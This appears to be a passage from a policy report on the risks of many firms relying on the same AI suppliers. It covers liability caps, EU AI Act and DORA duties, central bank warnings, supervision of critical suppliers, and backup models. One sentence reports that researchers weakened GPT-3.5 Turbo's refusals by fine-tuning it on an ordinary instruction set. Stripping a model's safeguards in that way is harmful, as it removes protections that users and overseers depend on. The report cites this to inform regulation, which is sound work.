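| Shared control | One firm decides changes for everyone | Members, who contribute money and staff | Case histories and research on delays |
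| Diversity | Everything stops at once | The adopter | Outages in which a second supplier helped |

### What suppliers promise their customers

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example pays its AI supplier 3,000 euros a month and loses 500,000 euros because the model mishandles dates. Under the standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months, which here is 36,000 euros. The clinic might recover nothing, because both companies provide the service "as is", with no warranty that the answers are accurate, and make the customer responsible for checking them. Their strongest promise is to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright.

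Amazon's standard terms for DynamoDB, the cloud database that failed in October 2025, give customers a 10% credit if it is available for at least 99% but less than 99.99% of a month. The database was unreachable for 2 hours 37 minutes, or about 0.35% of the month, so a customer spending $10,000 a month on it could expect a credit of about $1,000, regardless of how much the outage had cost them.

Courts may not always enforce a contract's cap on liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike crash at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue most of its case, including a claim of gross negligence. If Delta wins on that claim, suppliers will have a strong financial reason to release updates in stages.

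Suppliers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. Without a cap, a supplier whose model has 10,000 business customers would owe a billion euros if one fault cost each of them 100,000 euros. Insurers dislike this kind of risk because the claims all arrive together. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one supplier's error that caused thousands of losses at once. But a cap leaves the clinic to bear its share of the losses, even though it has much less power than the supplier to prevent the fault.

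Contracts can also give adopters information. Suppliers commonly promise to tell customers if someone steals their personal data, but they much less often promise to tell them if a model's answers get worse. A large bank might negotiate for that promise and the right to inspect the supplier, but a clinic probably couldn't.

The law can give smaller customers some of this bargaining power. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to put certain terms in their technology contracts. For important services, these include rights to inspect the supplier, notice of developments that could affect the service, and time to move elsewhere when the contract ends. Firms can also inspect a supplier jointly to spread the cost, as European banks and insurers have done with large cloud companies through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

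A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer and the maker of a defective component without proving negligence. Contracts can't take this right away. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might therefore be able to sue the model's supplier, but the clinic couldn't use the directive to recover its own lost income.

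The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a US bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving outsiders access that METR has had to obtain by agreement. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to tell adopters

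The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, a legal category that covers most foundation models, to give documentation to firms that build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, the form and maximum size of its inputs, its usage policy and the origin of its training data. It must also be good enough for those firms to understand what the model can and can't do.

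This might have helped the clinic a little, since it could have learned that most of the training text was American and guessed that British dates would cause trouble. The Act's list of required items doesn't mention test results, so even if the supplier had counted the model's date errors, it wouldn't have had to put the number in this documentation. If the clinic had bought a finished assistant from a software company, the documentation would have gone to that company. Suppliers of open-source models don't have to provide it unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

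An adopter that fine-tunes a model can become a supplier under the law. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The adopter then takes on the supplier's duties for its modification.

Very few adopters will come near this limit. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. A clinic that fine-tunes the model on ten million tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the limit. This spares thousands of small firms the paperwork of a model developer. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has damaged a safeguard. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's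 refusals by fine-tuning it with one pass through an ordinary set of instructions.

How an adopter uses the model matters more. The bank's assistant probably isn't "high-risk" under the Act if it only answers questions about loans, but it becomes high-risk if the bank starts using it to judge whether people can repay. The bank then becomes the system's legal provider and has to manage risks, test accuracy and arrange human oversight. It also needs a written agreement that commits the model's supplier to giving it the information and technical help it needs to comply.

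An EU amendment has delayed the start of these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation from suppliers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The same for models released before that date | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as judging creditworthiness | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
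| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Banks can already receive these suppliers' documentation, but the duties for high-risk systems, which would give banks the strongest reason to read it, will not apply to them for another year.

### What central banks have warned about

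Financial regulators have worried about shared AI models more openly than most. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) compared the danger with the 2008 crisis, when many lenders mispriced the same kind of risk. If banks rely on the same model components or data, an unnoticed error could lead them all to misjudge the same borrowers and then cut lending when the losses appear. Traders with similar models might sell at the same time, and an outage of one widely used model could stop many firms from making urgent payments.

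The Bank of England also gave reasons why these scenarios might not happen. Open-source models could keep the market from becoming too concentrated, for instance, and AI could help firms manage their risks better. But about half the firms in its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so many might not know what they had in common with their competitors.

The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, was less specific. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) called for supervisors to see more of how market participants use AI, so that they could detect "model-driven correlated exposures" and herding. The paper separately mentioned the financial system's reliance on a few technology providers, but it did not report that firms were already relying on the same models.

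ESRB (2025), a report from the EU's board for system-wide financial risks, also raised the use of similar models as a concern, listing it third after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of suppliers. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examined the subject for the European Central Bank and found that institutions could share a risk even when they used the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The bank and the clinic share their date problem in this way.

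Evidence that banks depend on the same models is harder to find. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whose models they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a survey that found few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power. Its organisers asked their own professional contacts, so the finding is only a rough indication.

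Investors who use the same kind of AI don't always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Simple learning algorithms coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved in varied and unpredictable ways, which might also worry a central bank. The Bank of England has begun its own simulations to look for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

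### Supervising the supplier directly

When O2's network failed, O2 had the legal duty even though its supplier, Ericsson, had the information. Direct supervision is meant to address this problem by letting regulators question the supplier.

DORA, the EU's law on technology in finance, requires every bank, insurer and investment firm it covers to keep a register of its technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors collected these registers before deciding which suppliers were critical. They considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it.

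The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), they include cloud companies, data centres, network operators and firms that make technology specifically for finance. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* mentions Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, although banks can use both companies' models through cloud companies that were on it.

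Britain has a similar scheme but organises it differently. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four suppliers, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | The three EU financial supervisors | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
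| First suppliers | 19, in November 2025 | 4, in July 2026 |
| Who oversees them | One lead supervisor for each supplier | The Bank of England and two other regulators, jointly |
| Main tools | Inspections and recommendations | Binding rules on resilience, testing and reporting incidents |

An EU supplier that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This would be hard to do when regulators designated the supplier partly because banks can't easily replace it.

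The Treasury expects to designate "only a small number" of suppliers under the British scheme, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes how the Treasury gives a supplier time to object before deciding whether to designate it. If an AI company became essential to banks within a few weeks, supervision could begin well after that.

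The parliamentary Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as banks use them more, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). But the regulators oversee only the resilience of a supplier's services. That clearly covers outages, but much less clearly covers a model that is always available and misjudges borrowers, which was one of the Bank of England's main worries. The bank remains responsible for using the model properly.

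It is too early to know whether supervision prevents failures. Amazon's large outage came a month before the EU put AWS on its list. An inspector probably would not have found the rare accident of timing that caused the outage. But a good inspector might have asked how Amazon would reconnect its servers if the database disappeared overnight, and Amazon had no established procedure for that.

BPI and IIB, two American banking trade groups, object to rules on systemic AI risk that apply only to banks. They argue that such risks are just as likely to arise in other sectors, so any rules should cover critical infrastructure generally. The groups have an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but their point is sound. DORA's registers would help a regulator find the banks affected by a faulty model, but not the clinics that use the same model.

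### Giving the technology to a standards body

A supplier can also give up some control by handing its technology to a standards body or foundation. Competitors then usually gain a lasting right to use the technology and a say in how it changes, so they can worry less that the original owner will raise the price or redesign it to suit its own products.

Transferring a standard does not change the copies people already use. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the existing maintainers stayed in charge of technical decisions. Someone who installed MCP the next day got the same software with the same weaknesses. A transfer may also leave out some of what made the technology dominant. Tesla, for example, opened its plug to other manufacturers but kept its charging stations.

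Later versions of a standard may be safer because more engineers can object to proposed changes, but they may also argue more. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. The group's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts between commercial interests as the internet became a business. Maintainers can often fix a programming mistake quickly without such a debate, but everyone has to agree on how to fix a weakness in the standard itself, such as CAN having no way to verify who sent a message.

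Somebody also has to pay for maintenance. OpenSSL had no dominant owner, and for years it had hardly any money. A foundation with rich members can maintain software better if the members pay for dull work such as security reviews, as well as the features they want. An adopter that suffers a loss may have nobody to sue, since open-source licences typically disclaim all liability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require foundations that support commercially used open-source software to have a security policy and cooperate with regulators. Most of these requirements start in December 2027, but regulators won't be able to fine foundations that break them.

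Shared control is therefore much more useful to adopters who fear what the owner might do with the technology than to those who fear a fault already in it.

### The price of a second supplier

An adopter can protect itself against outages by keeping a second model ready, without waiting for the supplier or a regulator. Suppose this costs the bank 40,000 euros a year, including fine-tuning and tests, and the backup works for 18 of the 20 hours a year when the main supplier is down. The backup is worth having if an hour without a working model costs the bank more than about 2,200 euros. An outage is unlikely to cost that much if the model answers questions about loans, since customers can phone instead, but quite likely to if it checks payments for fraud.

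The bank also has to test the backup with real work. DORA requires financial firms to have tested plans for leaving a supplier that supports an important function. The plan can be simple, and for many clinics the best fallback would be a receptionist writing appointments in a paper diary.

A bank that checks fraud with one supplier's model and processes payments with another's has trouble when either fails, because neither is a backup for the other. Backups can also fail together if everyone chooses the same one. Suppose supplier A handles 80% of an industry's requests and supplier B handles 20%. If A fails and all its customers switch to B, B gets five times its usual traffic and may fail as well. Each bank's plan could look sensible to its own managers, and only someone who could see all the plans would notice the problem.

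A second model helps less with wrong answers than with outages, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Suppose the clinic's model gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a second model answers the same 10,000 questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer to half of the 200, comparing the two exposes only 100 mistakes. If the second model also gets 100 other questions wrong, staff have to read 200 disagreements to correct 100 answers. That may well be worthwhile for doses of medicine. The clinic would still need another check, such as a pharmacist or a table of maximum doses, for the 100 mistakes both models made.

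Regulators could go further and limit how much of an industry one supplier may serve. The EU decided against rigid caps in DORA because they might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose. Financial firms must assess whether they depend too much on one supplier, but they may decide the dependence is acceptable.

In January 2020 the British government capped the Chinese supplier Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35%, on security grounds. BT, one of the largest operators, expected this to cost it £500 million over five years. That July the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The ban was meant to make the networks safer, but it also made them more dependent on Ericsson and Nokia, their main remaining suppliers. The government then set aside £250 million to attract new suppliers.

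### Can regulation entrench a supplier?

Rules for suppliers can protect the largest ones from competition. If compliance costs two million euros a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a supplier with revenue of two billion euros, but 20% for one with revenue of ten million. Cautious adopters may also prefer the supplier with the most safety documentation. DORA even lets suppliers ask to be added to its list of critical suppliers, which makes sense only if some expect the label to attract customers.

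*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. After Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration among these suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share.

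But the overall effect had disappeared by the end of that year. The effect persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. So the danger is real, and it seems to depend on how a rule works and how regulators enforce it.

Lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest suppliers. The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply only to the most powerful ones, and DORA's direct supervision only to suppliers that many important firms already depend on. In Britain, the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation, so a new AI company doesn't need the regulators' permission to sell to a bank. These limits answer much of the objection, although a small supplier may still have to satisfy its customers' lawyers.

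Other rules make it easier to leave a supplier. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. The saving will matter most to firms with a lot of stored data. The bank would still have to pay to fine-tune another model, and the clinic would still have to pay to test whether a new model can read British dates.
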